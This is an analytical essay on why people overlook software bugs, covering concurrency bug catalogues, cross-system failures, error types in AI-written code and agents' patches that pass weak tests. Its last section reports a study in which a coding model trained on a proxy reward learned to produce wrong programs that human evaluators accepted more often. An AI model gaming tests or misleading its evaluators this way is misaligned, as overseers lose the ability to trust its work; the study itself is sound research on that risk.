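Many failures between systems probably happen because the programmer didn't know how the other component behaved, and she would have seen the problem if she had read its code or manual. Tang and colleagues also studied 120 failures among seven widely used open-source systems that companies often run together. In one failure, the data-processing system Spark required file sizes to be zero or more, but the storage system HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, so Spark jobs that read them failed. Anyone who knew both facts would see the conflict at once, and the fix was to let Spark accept −1. The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was similar, because one team's software used metric units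 and the other's used US customary units.

Simple mismatches like these make up much of the collection. Of the 61 failures that involved exchanging data, 42 came from disagreements about names, addresses or the format of the data. Stale or inconsistent views of the other system's state caused only five of the 120 failures, and some of those came from not knowing that the other system had a special mode. Tang and colleagues also ran a very basic test, in which they wrote data through Spark or the database system Hive, read it back through various routes and found 15 discrepancies. Only 6% of Spark's own integration tests, which check that parts work together, involved any of the other systems it depends on. Many of these bugs had evidently survived because nobody had looked for them, so they aren't evidence of how much a reader can hold in mind.

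The collection probably undercounts failures that produce slightly wrong results, because people are more likely to report crashes. Of the 120 failures, 89 involved crashes. A bug that makes a shop overcharge a few customers when an item sells out might never appear in such a list.

At least one of the 120 would still be difficult for a reader who knew both systems. Flink, another data-processing system, requests containers, which are portions of a machine's computing capacity, from a resource manager called YARN. Every half second, Flink requested any new containers it needed plus all those it was still waiting for. This works if YARN responds within half a second. When Flink needed many containers, YARN took longer, so Flink requested the same containers again.

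Suppose Flink needs one more container in each round and receives no response. It requests one, then two, then three, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 after n rounds. The total passes 4,000 in round 89, about 44 seconds after the first request, although Flink needs only 89 containers. The extra requests also overload YARN, which slows its responses further. To see this, even a reader who knows the half-second interval and YARN's usual delay has to trace the two systems forward together. The reader must keep track of what Flink is waiting for, what it has already requested and how far behind YARN has fallen, and each of these affects the others.

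The developers first made the interval adjustable, and about six months later they tried removing requests from the list sooner. They finally rewrote the interaction so that Flink no longer had to wait for each container to start. This sequence doesn't prove that they misunderstood the bug, because quick workarounds also take less work than a rewrite.

Reading the other component is therefore enough when one fact in it contradicts the assumption, as the −1 did. When the failure depends on how both systems change over time, the reader also has to trace them together. Even that isn't enough if the missing fact isn't in either component. A reader couldn't have learned from the code of Google's new quota system that engineers had left an old reporting system running beside it.

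Field studies rarely show which of these situations a programmer was in. Developers who know a codebase well have more facts about it, larger chunks and a better idea of where to look, so comparing veterans with newcomers varies all three at once. Failure records are even less informative, because they don't show whether anyone read both sides before the failure. An observer could learn more by giving the developer the missing fact. In the jEdit study, for example, an observer could have told a developer that a method also ran at other times, then asked whether his change was still safe.

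## Catalogues of concurrency bugs and edge-case failures

Several teams have each taken a hundred or more real bugs that had already been explained and worked out how little has to happen for the program to fail. Their catalogues show how large each failing scenario was, but not what a programmer was thinking when she missed the bug. Working memory would be an obvious reason for missing bugs if they usually needed a dozen interacting steps, but if they usually need three or four, many readers could probably follow the scenario but never think of it.

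### How much has to go wrong

Lu, Park and colleagues, in *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), studied 105 concurrency bugs in the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of memory accesses whose order guarantees the failure. An access is a single read or write of a variable or, in a deadlock, a single acquisition or release of a lock. Gong, Lin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026), did similar work on 200 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system.

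Two other studies examined distributed systems. *TaxDC* (Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman and colleagues, 2016) analyses 104 bugs that depend on the timing of messages, crashes and restarts. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) covers 198 user-reported failures, whether or not they depended on timing. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many input conditions must combine to make a program fail, using data that included medical device recalls.

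| Catalogue | Cases | Enough to cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 105 concurrency bugs | one or two threads in 96%; an order among at most four accesses in 92% |
| Gong and colleagues | 200 concurrency bugs | one or two threads in 98.5% |
| Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues | 104 timing bugs across machines | one badly timed event in 92% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 198 failures of all kinds | at most three events in 90%; at most three machines in 98% |
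| Kuhn and colleagues | 109 medical device recalls | at most two conditions in 97% |

Some of these programs run hundreds of threads, but two are nearly always enough to trigger a bug. Heavy use exposes concurrency bugs mainly because it gives the two threads more chances to interfere with each other. Of the 74 bugs in Lu's collection that weren't deadlocks, 22 depend on the order of two accesses, 33 on three, 12 on four and 7 on more than four. Most estimates of working memory range from three to five items, so a reader who knows the scenario should usually be able to keep it in mind. Four accesses may still be difficult, since she also has to remember which thread made each one and what value the thread found.

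Some failures need a combination of input conditions. For example, a shop's software might miscalculate shipping only for orders that have both a coupon and gift wrapping. Among the product recalls that Kuhn and colleagues report, the most complex failure needed four conditions, and the US standards agency NIST has never seen one that needed more than six. But even small combinations can be hard to find by reading code. A program with 20 yes-or-no settings has 190 pairs of settings, each with four possible combinations of values, or 760 combinations in all. A tester can cover them all in eight well-chosen runs. A reader can easily think about any one of them, but the code may not give her a reason to pick the one that causes the failure.

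### A race in three steps

One of the MySQL bugs in Lu's catalogue takes only three steps. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```c
/* thread A */
if (thd->proc_info)                /* A1: is there a text? */
    fputs(thd->proc_info, out);    /* A2: print it */

/* thread B */
thd->proc_info = NULL;             /* B1: there is no text now */
```

Here `proc_info` points to a text that describes what a connection to the database is doing, and `NULL` means there is no text. Thread A checks that the text exists before printing it. Thread B, in another part of the program, clears the pointer. The steps can happen in three orders:

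1. A1, A2, B1: thread A finds the text and prints it, and then B clears the pointer.
2. B1, A1: B clears the pointer first, so A finds no text and skips the printing.
3. A1, B1, A2: A finds the text, B clears the pointer, and A tries to print a text that is no longer there. The server crashes.

An invariant is a condition that must stay true for the code to work. The invariant broken here is that a pointer that passed thread A's check still points to a text when A uses it. A reader who sees the third order written out needs to follow only one variable and two positions in the code. To come up with that order unaided, the reader must first know that another thread can clear the pointer, and thread A's lines don't refer to any other thread.

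Lu and colleagues call this an atomicity violation, meaning that other code interrupts steps the programmer expected to run as a unit. They found 51 of them and suggest that programmers make this mistake because they think sequentially. The double redemption in the online shop is another example, but almost any overlap between the two requests triggers it. MySQL crashes only if thread B acts in the instant between two neighbouring operations, so testers are unlikely to see the crash by chance. A Mozilla developer complained that he used the program all day and hit a similarly elusive bug only once a day.

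In 24 of the bugs, a few of which also count as atomicity violations, programmers relied on an order that nothing enforced. One line in Mozilla creates a thread and stores a reference to it in `mThread`, which the new thread reads. Creating the thread and storing the reference are separate steps, so a fast thread can read `mThread` before the reference is stored, even though it is natural to assume that the whole line finishes before the thread does anything.

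Messages between machines cause the same trouble. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues describe a MapReduce bug in which one machine tells a second to start a task, and soon afterwards a third tells the second to stop it. If the stop message arrives first, the second machine ignores it and later starts the task anyway. The researchers suspect that developers expect a message sent directly to arrive before one that depends on a detour through another machine. It usually does, which would explain why developers don't think of the opposite order.

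### Finding the scenario and following it

If the main difficulty is finding the scenario that causes a failure, programmers should do much better once they have it. Mozilla's programmers closed one bug report because they couldn't reproduce the failure, then fixed the bug after somebody worked out how to trigger it reliably. In another case, they gave up trying to reproduce the failure and wrote a patch based on a wrong guess. These cases suggest that the programmers had lacked the scenario, but a reliable way to trigger the failure may also have helped by letting them experiment and test their patches.

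Concurrency bugs in the Linux kernel last a long time. Where Gong and colleagues could identify the change that introduced the bug, the fix came an average of 1,258 days later, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general. Only 7.5% of the concurrency bugs came with a way to reproduce them. Of the 85 bugs whose discovery was documented, developers still found 56 by hand, through code review, debugging and in-house testing. Some bugs may also have lasted because they rarely caused trouble.

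Some failing scenarios are short but hard to find. A function in the kernel's USB code takes a lock and then calls another function. Four calls down, the code tries to take the same lock again and waits forever, because it already holds it. A reader who follows the calls has to remember little more than that the lock is held. But one of the calls goes through a pointer that can lead to many functions, and only one of them causes the deadlock.

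Faulty patches are evidence that even a known scenario can be hard to follow. For 17 of the 57 Mozilla bugs, Lu and colleagues found at least one faulty patch before the correct one. In one of these bugs, several threads shut down at about the same time, and the last one frees a shared table. The others must finish marking entries in the table before it is freed. The first patch added a flag that the last thread set before freeing the table, and the others skipped the marking if they found it set.

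The patch still fails if a thread checks the flag, finds it clear, and pauses. The last thread can then set the flag and free the table, and the paused thread resumes and marks entries that no longer exist. This is the same kind of gap between check and use as in the MySQL code. The final version added a second flag, which a marking thread sets before it checks the first flag and clears when it has finished. The last thread waits for the second flag to clear before it frees the table.

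Whoever wrote the first patch knew that these two operations could happen in the wrong order, so they probably hadn't overlooked the second thread. They may have lost track of the possible orders, or checked only the one in the bug report. Lu and colleagues take such patches as a sign that programmers find concurrent execution hard to reason about, but they don't say how often patches for ordinary Mozilla bugs are faulty, for comparison. Of the 23 faulty patches, six only made the original failure rarer and five introduced new concurrency bugs, but the other 12 introduced errors unrelated to concurrency.

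In *A Study of Student Strategies for the Corrective Maintenance of Concurrent Software*, Fleming, Kraemer and colleagues (2008) asked 15 students in a graduate-level class to think aloud while they diagnosed and repaired a fault in a multi-threaded program. All of them ran the program to learn about it, but those who relied mainly on running it failed to find the fault. The students who found it and were confident in their diagnosis all recognised that the code broke a standard pattern of concurrent programming. They also worked out detailed models of particular executions, much like diagrams that show the order of events in each thread.

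Recognising the pattern takes knowledge, and a reader who recognises it knows which scenario to suspect. Working out the execution helps her follow that scenario. The successful students did both, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and better programmers may be more likely to do both. It suggests that imagining a second thread in a general way isn't enough, and that someone has to lay out the steps.

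### Inputs that nobody tries

People overlook simple scenarios in code without threads too. Positive test bias is the habit of testing an idea mainly on cases where it should hold. In the 1990s, Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and their colleagues studied it in software testing by giving people a program's specification and examining the tests they chose. Participants mostly tried inputs the specification said the program should handle, and neglected those it should reject. In *Analyses of Factors Related to Positive Test Bias in Software Testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman report that expertise and a more complete specification reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

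For the shop, a positive test might be an order of two shirts, and a negative test an order of minus two. Braz and colleagues showed reviewers code that didn't check the quantity, and most of them missed the problem at first. Tracing an order of minus two shirts takes no more working memory than tracing an order of two. The bug is hard to spot because a reader checking whether the code does its job naturally thinks of ordinary orders.

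Positive test bias doesn't explain every neglected case, however. An order of exactly 50.00 is valid input, so a tester could run a hundred positive tests without trying it. To catch the wrong comparison by testing, she has to pick values at the boundary of a rule as well as values that break it. A more complete specification should help with both, since it lists cases that people would otherwise have to think of themselves.

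Programmers also neglect error-handling code. Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they cut off all or most users or lost most of the data. In 92% of these, the program had detected an earlier, survivable error and then handled it badly. When one database failed to split a large table, the handler just logged the error and continued, although the database had already removed the old table's record. Another handler contained little more than the comment "TODO", and when it failed, a user had to kill leftover processes on a cluster of 4,000 machines.

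Yuan and colleagues judge that 35% of the catastrophic failures came from mistakes of this sort, which a reader could notice without knowing the system. In another 23%, the handler was specific to the system but so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the error. One of these, in the database HBase, takes seven steps to reach:

1. The master machine assigns part of a table to a server.
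2. The server opens it.
3. The master starts to record that it is open.
4. The server dies.
5. The master assigns the same part to another server.
6. That server opens it too.
7. The master's attempt to record the first opening fails, and the error handler shuts down the entire cluster.

A reader can look at the handler and ask whether one failed record is a good reason to shut everything down, without imagining any of the first six steps. Counting the events in a failure can therefore greatly overstate how much a reader needs to hold in mind. But Yuan and colleagues already knew where each bug was when they called it easy to detect, and a reviewer would have to find it among hundreds of handlers.

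The remaining 34% involved errors that the developers hadn't anticipated. In one, a computer with faulty memory read data from a shared file system, and almost every block looked corrupt. It reported these blocks as corrupt, and the system accepted the reports without checking them. Soon nobody could read the data, although the stored copies were fine. The chain of events is easy to follow, but somebody has to suspect that the machine reporting the damage is the faulty one.

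### Longer scenarios

Of the failures that Yuan and colleagues collected, 77% required a combination of events, and the order usually mattered. One failure in the file system HDFS takes three ordinary events. A user uploads a block of data, which gets version number 100 and goes on a list of blocks to copy to a second machine. The user then adds to the block, which raises its version to 101, but the list still has 100. When the second machine starts up, the first machine doesn't copy the block to it because the versions don't match. A reader can work through this bug two facts at a time, as with the stale total in the shop.

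The timing bugs across machines are often longer than the single badly timed event in the table suggests. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues wrote out the steps of each bug, and the median was nine. At least one fault, such as a crash or a timeout, was necessary in 63% of them. The longest example they present, from the coordination service ZooKeeper, has 23 steps. In outline:

1. A machine restarts and begins to copy the current data from the leader.
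2. During the copying, update 15 arrives. The machine applies it in memory but doesn't write it to its log on disk.
3. The copying ends. Update 16 arrives, and the machine records it both in memory and on disk.
4. The machine crashes before it has saved the contents of its memory, and restarts.
5. The leader sends it every update from 17 onwards, so update 15 is missing from that machine for good.

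A reader who tries to imagine this failure from the beginning has to combine a restart, a badly timed update and a crash at the wrong moment. But the leader's choice in the last step makes sense only if a log that contains update 16 also contains every earlier update. A reader who knows this rule can look for code that breaks it, and the second and third steps are enough to show the violation. A long counterexample may have a short explanation, but a reader has to know the rule or work it out to find that explanation.

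The hardest case in the collection may not have such a shortcut. In the database Cassandra, three updates run at once through a procedure meant to keep several machines in agreement. Data becomes corrupt only if three pairs of messages each arrive in a particular order. The researchers took a full day to understand the bug, even though they had the bug report and were looking for nothing else. It was the only one of the 104 bugs that needed three badly timed events, while seven others needed two.

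The exceptions in the other catalogues are large for different reasons. Four of Lu's 105 bugs needed more than two threads or an event outside the program. One was a deadlock among three threads, each waiting for the next. Another could happen only if a different program changed the same file at the same time. In a third, a MySQL monitor deliberately crashed the server if a thread waited too long for a lock, because a wait that long was taken to mean the thread was stuck. With 2,048 threads running, ordinary waits exceeded the limit. Although this bug involved many threads, a reader can understand it without picturing them all, because a longer queue simply means a longer wait.

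Extra variables can burden a reader more than extra threads do. About a third of Lu's non-deadlock bugs involved more than one variable, and most of those that needed more than four accesses had more than two variables or more than two threads. In one Mozilla bug, three variables hold a text, the position where its visible part starts, and the length of that part. Suppose the text has ten characters, and the visible part starts at position 6 and is four characters long. Counting from zero, the last visible character is at position 9 (6 + 4 − 1). One thread now cuts the text to five characters. If another thread draws the text before the first has corrected the start and the length, it tries to read position 9, which no longer exists. No variable is wrong by itself, so a reader has to relate all three at a moment when only one has changed.

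The Linux figures need similar caution. Of the 200 kernel bugs, 27.5% appear only when an interrupt occurs. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor drop its current work and run other code. Gong and colleagues don't count that code as a separate thread, so one of their two-thread deadlocks has three sequences of steps to follow: the two threads and the code run by an interrupt that breaks into the first.

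### Bugs outside the catalogues

A bug gets into a catalogue only if someone notices the failure, explains it and, in most cases, fixes it. Lu and colleagues searched databases with more than half a million reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock". From the thousands of matches, they picked about 500 that had clear explanations and confirmed 105. Kuhn and colleagues could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the rest lacked detail. Gong and colleagues tested their keyword search on 100 randomly chosen kernel changes. Five of these fixed concurrency bugs, and the search missed two of the five because their descriptions didn't use the usual words.

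This selection probably makes bugs look smaller than they are. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues note that complicated bugs may be harder to fix and so less likely to appear in studies like theirs. The effect could be large. If half of all concurrency bugs had small failing scenarios and half had large ones, and people explained 90% of the small ones but only 10% of the large ones, then 90% of the bugs in a catalogue would be small, close to what Lu and colleagues found. Those rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Lu and colleagues argue that bugs which nobody reports or fixes are unlikely to be as important. That is reasonable for a crash that never happens, but less so for an error that changes data without anyone noticing.

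The catalogues also leave out bugs that reviewers or the original programmers caught before release. Small bugs could make up 92% of the surviving bugs and still be much easier to catch than large ones, if programmers write far more of them. So we can't tell from these studies how quickly detection falls as the failing scenario grows. The studies do show that many bugs with only two threads and two or three relevant steps got past the people who wrote and checked the code. Those people probably missed them because they didn't think of the failing scenario, rather than because of its size.

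## What kinds of errors AI-written code contains

AI models learn to program largely from public code, which contains bugs, so they probably repeat many of the mistakes that people make. It is hard to tell from published error counts how difficult those mistakes are to spot, because researchers usually sort errors by what goes wrong rather than by what a reader must do to notice them.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest overview and now covers 126 studies up to June 2026. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing. Stability bugs, which include crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain, appeared in 59%, and syntax bugs in 48%. These are shares of studies, so a study that found one syntax bug counts as much as one that found a thousand. Half of the studies relied on public collections such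 as HumanEval, whose exercises each ask for one short function, so the resulting code can't contain an error that spans files.

### Sorting errors by what a reader must do

The review includes examples of at least six kinds of reading task, but its categories cut across them.

| What the reader must do | An error in AI-written code | Category in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Read one place | A bracket that is never closed | syntax |
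| Combine several places | Arguments in the wrong order | functional |
| Follow stored state | A wrong starting value that later results build on | functional |
| Find an interleaving | A deadlock | stability |
| Think of an unusual input | A check for lower-case keys that crashes if a key is a number | functional |
| Notice something absent | A function that calls itself and has no condition for stopping | system |

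A short function by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, uses the wrong starting value. The function should find the fewest changes that make a list alternate between two values. The list 1, 2, 1, 2 already alternates, so the answer is 0, but the function returns 2. It fills a table with the results 0, 1, 1, 2, each based on earlier ones, and returns the last. A reader has to trace the table to find the error, yet the review puts it in the same category as a call to the wrong function.

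Sorting errors by the reading needed to find them also takes judgement. The crash on a numeric key happens in a single line, and any Python programmer could explain it once they thought of a dictionary whose keys aren't text, but they would have to think of that case first. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix. The respondents found misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose.

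### What automatic analysers count

Two large studies from 2025 used static analysers, which examine code without running it and report anything that matches a list of rules. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and three models. The models' code was simpler, more repetitive and about seven lines shorter on average. It had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and errors in assigning variables, while people's code had more flawed algorithms and badly handled exceptions. The models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people in Python but 22,000 more in Java. Many of these defects wouldn't make a program give a wrong answer, since the rules also cover things like unused variables and functions with too many branches.

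Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models 4,442 Java tasks and checked the results with SonarQube, an analyser that their employer sells. Concurrency errors made up 9.81% of the bugs in Claude Sonnet 4's code (about 41 bugs), compared with 1.26% to 2.82% for the other four models (about five to seven bugs each). Sonnet 4 wrote 29% more lines than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had about eight times as many concurrency bugs, so length explains little of the difference. It may have used threads more often and so had more chances to misuse them. Newer models have since replaced all those in both studies.

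Static analysers undercount errors that span files, partly because researchers don't always give them the whole program. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed functions in isolation, so a call could look correct even if it contradicted a definition elsewhere. But even with the whole program, an analyser needs a rule to apply. It can report a call with a missing argument, because that is wrong in any program. No such general rule catches the swapped arguments in the online shop's `shipping(cart.weight(), price)`, since both are numbers and Python accepts them in either order. The stale total breaks a rule specific to the shop, that the total must equal the sum of the items' prices, and nobody has written that rule in a form a tool can check. Some analysers do follow values from file to file, but mostly to find general patterns, such as user input that ends up in a database command.

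Analysers also have few rules for detecting timing errors. Of the rules that Cotroneo and colleagues applied, only 1 of the 350 for Python and 11 of the 226 for Java concerned timing. If an analyser reports few concurrency errors, the code may contain few, or the analyser may have few rules for detecting them.

### Concurrent programs that compile and run

A model checker is better suited to timing errors. It explores the different orders in which a program's threads can run, up to set limits, and reports any order that leads to a failure. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker called Java Pathfinder to test programs written by 23 AI models. The 115 tasks were 43 problems from a standard textbook on concurrency and 72 variants. One task was to write a counter that several threads can safely increase.

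Each task specified a small number of threads and repetitions to limit the number of possible execution orders. For each problem, the researchers measured how many steps deep the checker had to search in a correct solution, then let it search up to ten times as deep in the models' programs, within a time limit. A program passed only if it compiled and the checker reported no errors.

GPT-5 did best, with 89 of its 115 programs passing on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 had 78 and Gemini 3 Pro had 76. The table compares the error counts of these three models with those of the other 20.

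| | Three best models | Other 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 345 | 2,300 |
| Passed | 70% | 25% |
| Compilation errors | 3 | about 1,200 |
| Uncaught exceptions | 30 | 67 |
| Races | 18 | 53 |
| Deadlocks | 13 | 34 |
| Races and deadlocks per 100 programs that compiled | 9 | 8 |

The best models made almost no errors that a compiler catches, but races and deadlocks were about as common in their compiled programs as in other models'. The comparison is rough because the paper's printed totals don't match the sums of its columns, and weaker models may have produced compilable code mainly for the easier tasks. Races were the most common concurrency error, followed by deadlocks. The checker found no starvation, in which a thread never gets a turn. Uncaught exceptions were more common than races or deadlocks, but they can come from bad timing or from ordinary mistakes.

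Successfully compiling and running concurrent code is weak evidence that it is correct, because each run follows only one interleaving. If a race causes a failure in one run out of a thousand, a hundred test runs still have about a 90% chance of all passing.

Even the checker's labels don't show what a reader would have to do. In one of the deadlocks, two worker threads wait forever for new jobs. The likely cause is a missing instruction to shut them down, so a reader would need to notice the omission rather than work out how the threads interleave. Another program stores vehicles' locations in a structure designed for many threads but never starts a second thread. It ran without errors but failed the task. Its update method checks that a vehicle exists and then stores the new location, much like the check and save in `redeem`. The gap between the two steps is harmless here because the program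 never removes a vehicle, but a reader would have to check that.

The checker also uses a narrower definition of a race than the one that covers the double redemption. It reports a race when two threads use the same variable without coordination and at least one writes to it, even if the result never changes. It could pass code like `redeem` if the database coordinated each load and save properly, even though both customers would still get the discount.

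Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed and confirmed that 106 were correct. Four of the other nine passed the wrong variables while running, and two had threads that didn't interact as the task required. Some failures may not be due to errors in the code. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failed programs, 15 failed because the checker or its environment stopped early. All the programs had to fit in one file, so the results don't cover concurrency errors that span components.

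### Patches that pass the tests

AI agents can search a project, edit several files and run the tests, so they have more chances to introduce errors between files. Researchers often assess them with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each report, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, including those the developers added with their own fix. These tests check that the developers' fix works, but they weren't designed to catch every incorrect patch.

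*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that passed every test but was incomplete. The task was to change the output format of `escape`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses into links after reversing what `escape` did. The developers updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape`, so `urlize` still expected the old format, and the tests missed the error because they checked only `escape`.

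A reviewer who looks only at Trae's changes will see a correct edit to `escape`. To find the error, she has to know or discover that `urlize` depends on the old format, and as with the stale total, the hard part is knowing to look elsewhere.

Other wrong patches can be caught with less searching. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a task in which Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The developers wrote `str(passwd)`, which converts the password to text if necessary. In 25 cases, the agents' patches passed `passwd` unchanged, which fails if the password was entered as a number. The original tests used only text passwords, so they missed the error. A reader can see the whole error in one line if she thinks of a numeric password, such as `12345` without quotation marks.

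It is unclear how many accepted patches are wrong. Yu and colleagues ran stricter tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, and 2,184 (about 20%) failed. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Li and colleagues' additional tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by only 4.2% to 9.0%.

Some of the uncertainty is about what counts as wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarises an audit of 877 patches that had passed, 260 of which behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Researchers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, because it wasn't always clear what the program should do. If those 77 were typical of the 260, between 8.5% and 28% of all the patches were wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were wrong. Li and colleagues report that 29.6% of the patches were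 incorrect, apparently from the same audit, but that is the share that behaved differently from the developers' fix.

These tests may also miss some of the errors that are hardest for a reader to find. Li and colleagues created their tests by making small changes to the functions that the developers' fix had modified and looking for changes that the existing tests didn't detect. Yu and colleagues first looked for untested lines in the same function or class as the fix, because analysing the whole program would have taken too many resources. Both methods could easily overlook an error if an agent's patch broke something in a distant file that the developers never touched.

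### Rejections, later fixes and reverts

Records from real projects show what people did with agents' code, which is only loosely related to what was wrong with it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. In 126 of them, the code clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said it didn't work. Another 110 were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the remaining 117 had no visible reason.

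Clear cases of wrong code were even rarer in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which lists 19 incorrect and 15 incomplete implementations among 600 rejected pull requests. The most common reason for rejection was that no reviewer engaged with the change. Errors that no reviewer looked for would not be counted, so these numbers don't show that errors were rare. Accepted code often got little visible scrutiny as well. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 288 showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any.

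Fixes after merging are somewhat better evidence. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific merged change within 30 days. Among changes from the same period in 2025, 3.7% of agents' and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

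The study counted a fix only if it edited at least one of the same files as the original change, which makes delocalized errors harder to find. If an agent adds the line to `checkout.py` that drops sold-out items, and a developer later repairs the stale total by editing only `cart.py`, the repair wouldn't count. A repair made two months later, when somebody noticed the overcharging, wouldn't count either.

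Management at the company that He and colleagues studied had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Among the 564 of 802 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Across the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That share should have risen if AI had filled the code with errors that quickly broke things, so the slight fall is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

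A developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a failure and traces it to that change, and the developer prefers undoing the change to repairing it. A crash on release day often leads to a revert. The stale total might not, because the customer may never check the bill, and a developer who does find the error can correct it with one line. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. By the researchers' estimates, reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

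Another limitation is that much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the data ended in April 2026, because the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose fastest after November 2025. By comparison, concurrency bugs in the Linux kernel took an average of more than three years to fix.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers followed their AI-authored changes with bug fixes. In the two weeks after such a change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 overall, faster than pull requests in general, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old errors or new ones. The company's flat revert rate is compatible with the higher fix rate for agents' code in open-source projects, because the two rates measure different reactions to different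 code.

### Whether newer models leave harder errors

There is good evidence that newer models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain should on average be harder to see. The best models in CONCUR made three compilation errors in 345 programs. In the SonarQube study, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77% of the functional tests, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Its mistakes in branches and loops fell from about 82 to 62 even though it wrote more code, but its concurrency bugs rose from five to about 41.

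But the new mix of errors wasn't necessarily harder for a reader to spot. SonarQube rated about 58 of Sonnet 4's bugs as blockers, its most severe grade, and one rule, against leaving files and connections open, accounted for 54 of the bugs it reported. To spot these bugs, a reader has to notice a missing instruction, but can often do so within one function. The concurrency bugs also matched known patterns, because the analyser only finds bugs that do.

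Deep errors can make up a larger share of all errors even as their number falls. Suppose an old model makes 90 shallow errors and 10 deep ones, and a new model makes 20 shallow and 5 deep. The deep share doubles from 10% to 20%, although the number of deep errors halves. A reviewer of the new model's code has fewer errors of both kinds to find, but she can't conclude from the code's tidy appearance that it has no deep ones.

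Test results don't show whether errors that survive testing are becoming more or less common. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 patches by an agent that used GPT-4, in which 12.75% of all the patches were wrong but passed the tests. Yu and colleagues report 20% for more recent agents, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs is a share of only the patches that passed and comes from a different way of judging them. Whether testing removes an error depends on whether a test triggers it, not on how much a reader must hold in mind to see it, so a missing `str()` can survive testing just as an inconsistency between `escape` and `urlize` can.

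Newer models leave fewer errors that a compiler or a quick look would catch, so other kinds probably make up a larger share of those that remain. None of these studies counted how many facts a reader must combine to see each error, so they can't show whether errors that require combining the most facts have become more or less common. Several of the remaining errors described here are easy to understand once someone points to the other function, the missing instruction or the unusual input.

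## Experiments in which people judge AI-written code

To learn which errors people overlook, an experimenter has to give them code, ask whether it works and check their answers. Two groups of researchers did this with AI-written code in 2024. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they used, so the results are out of date about the models, but the people judging the code haven't changed.

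### Ten minutes and a few simple tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training a model to win people's approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. They used a small coding model and APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

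Developers normally train models on people's ratings, but the researchers had too few ratings of programs, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators often judged a program by running it on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They counted a test as simple if many of the model's earlier programs had passed it.

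Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. The programs covered 250 problems. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests on it, and earned more for correct judgments. No student saw the same problem twice or knew which version of the model had written a program.

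| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted (false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Training barely changed the share of correct programs, but the share the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. Their verdicts on the trained model's programs were only slightly more accurate than chance. The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of problems can't explain the increase in those rates. Nine of the ten students made more errors judging the trained model's programs than the original model's, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so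 they weren't trying less hard.

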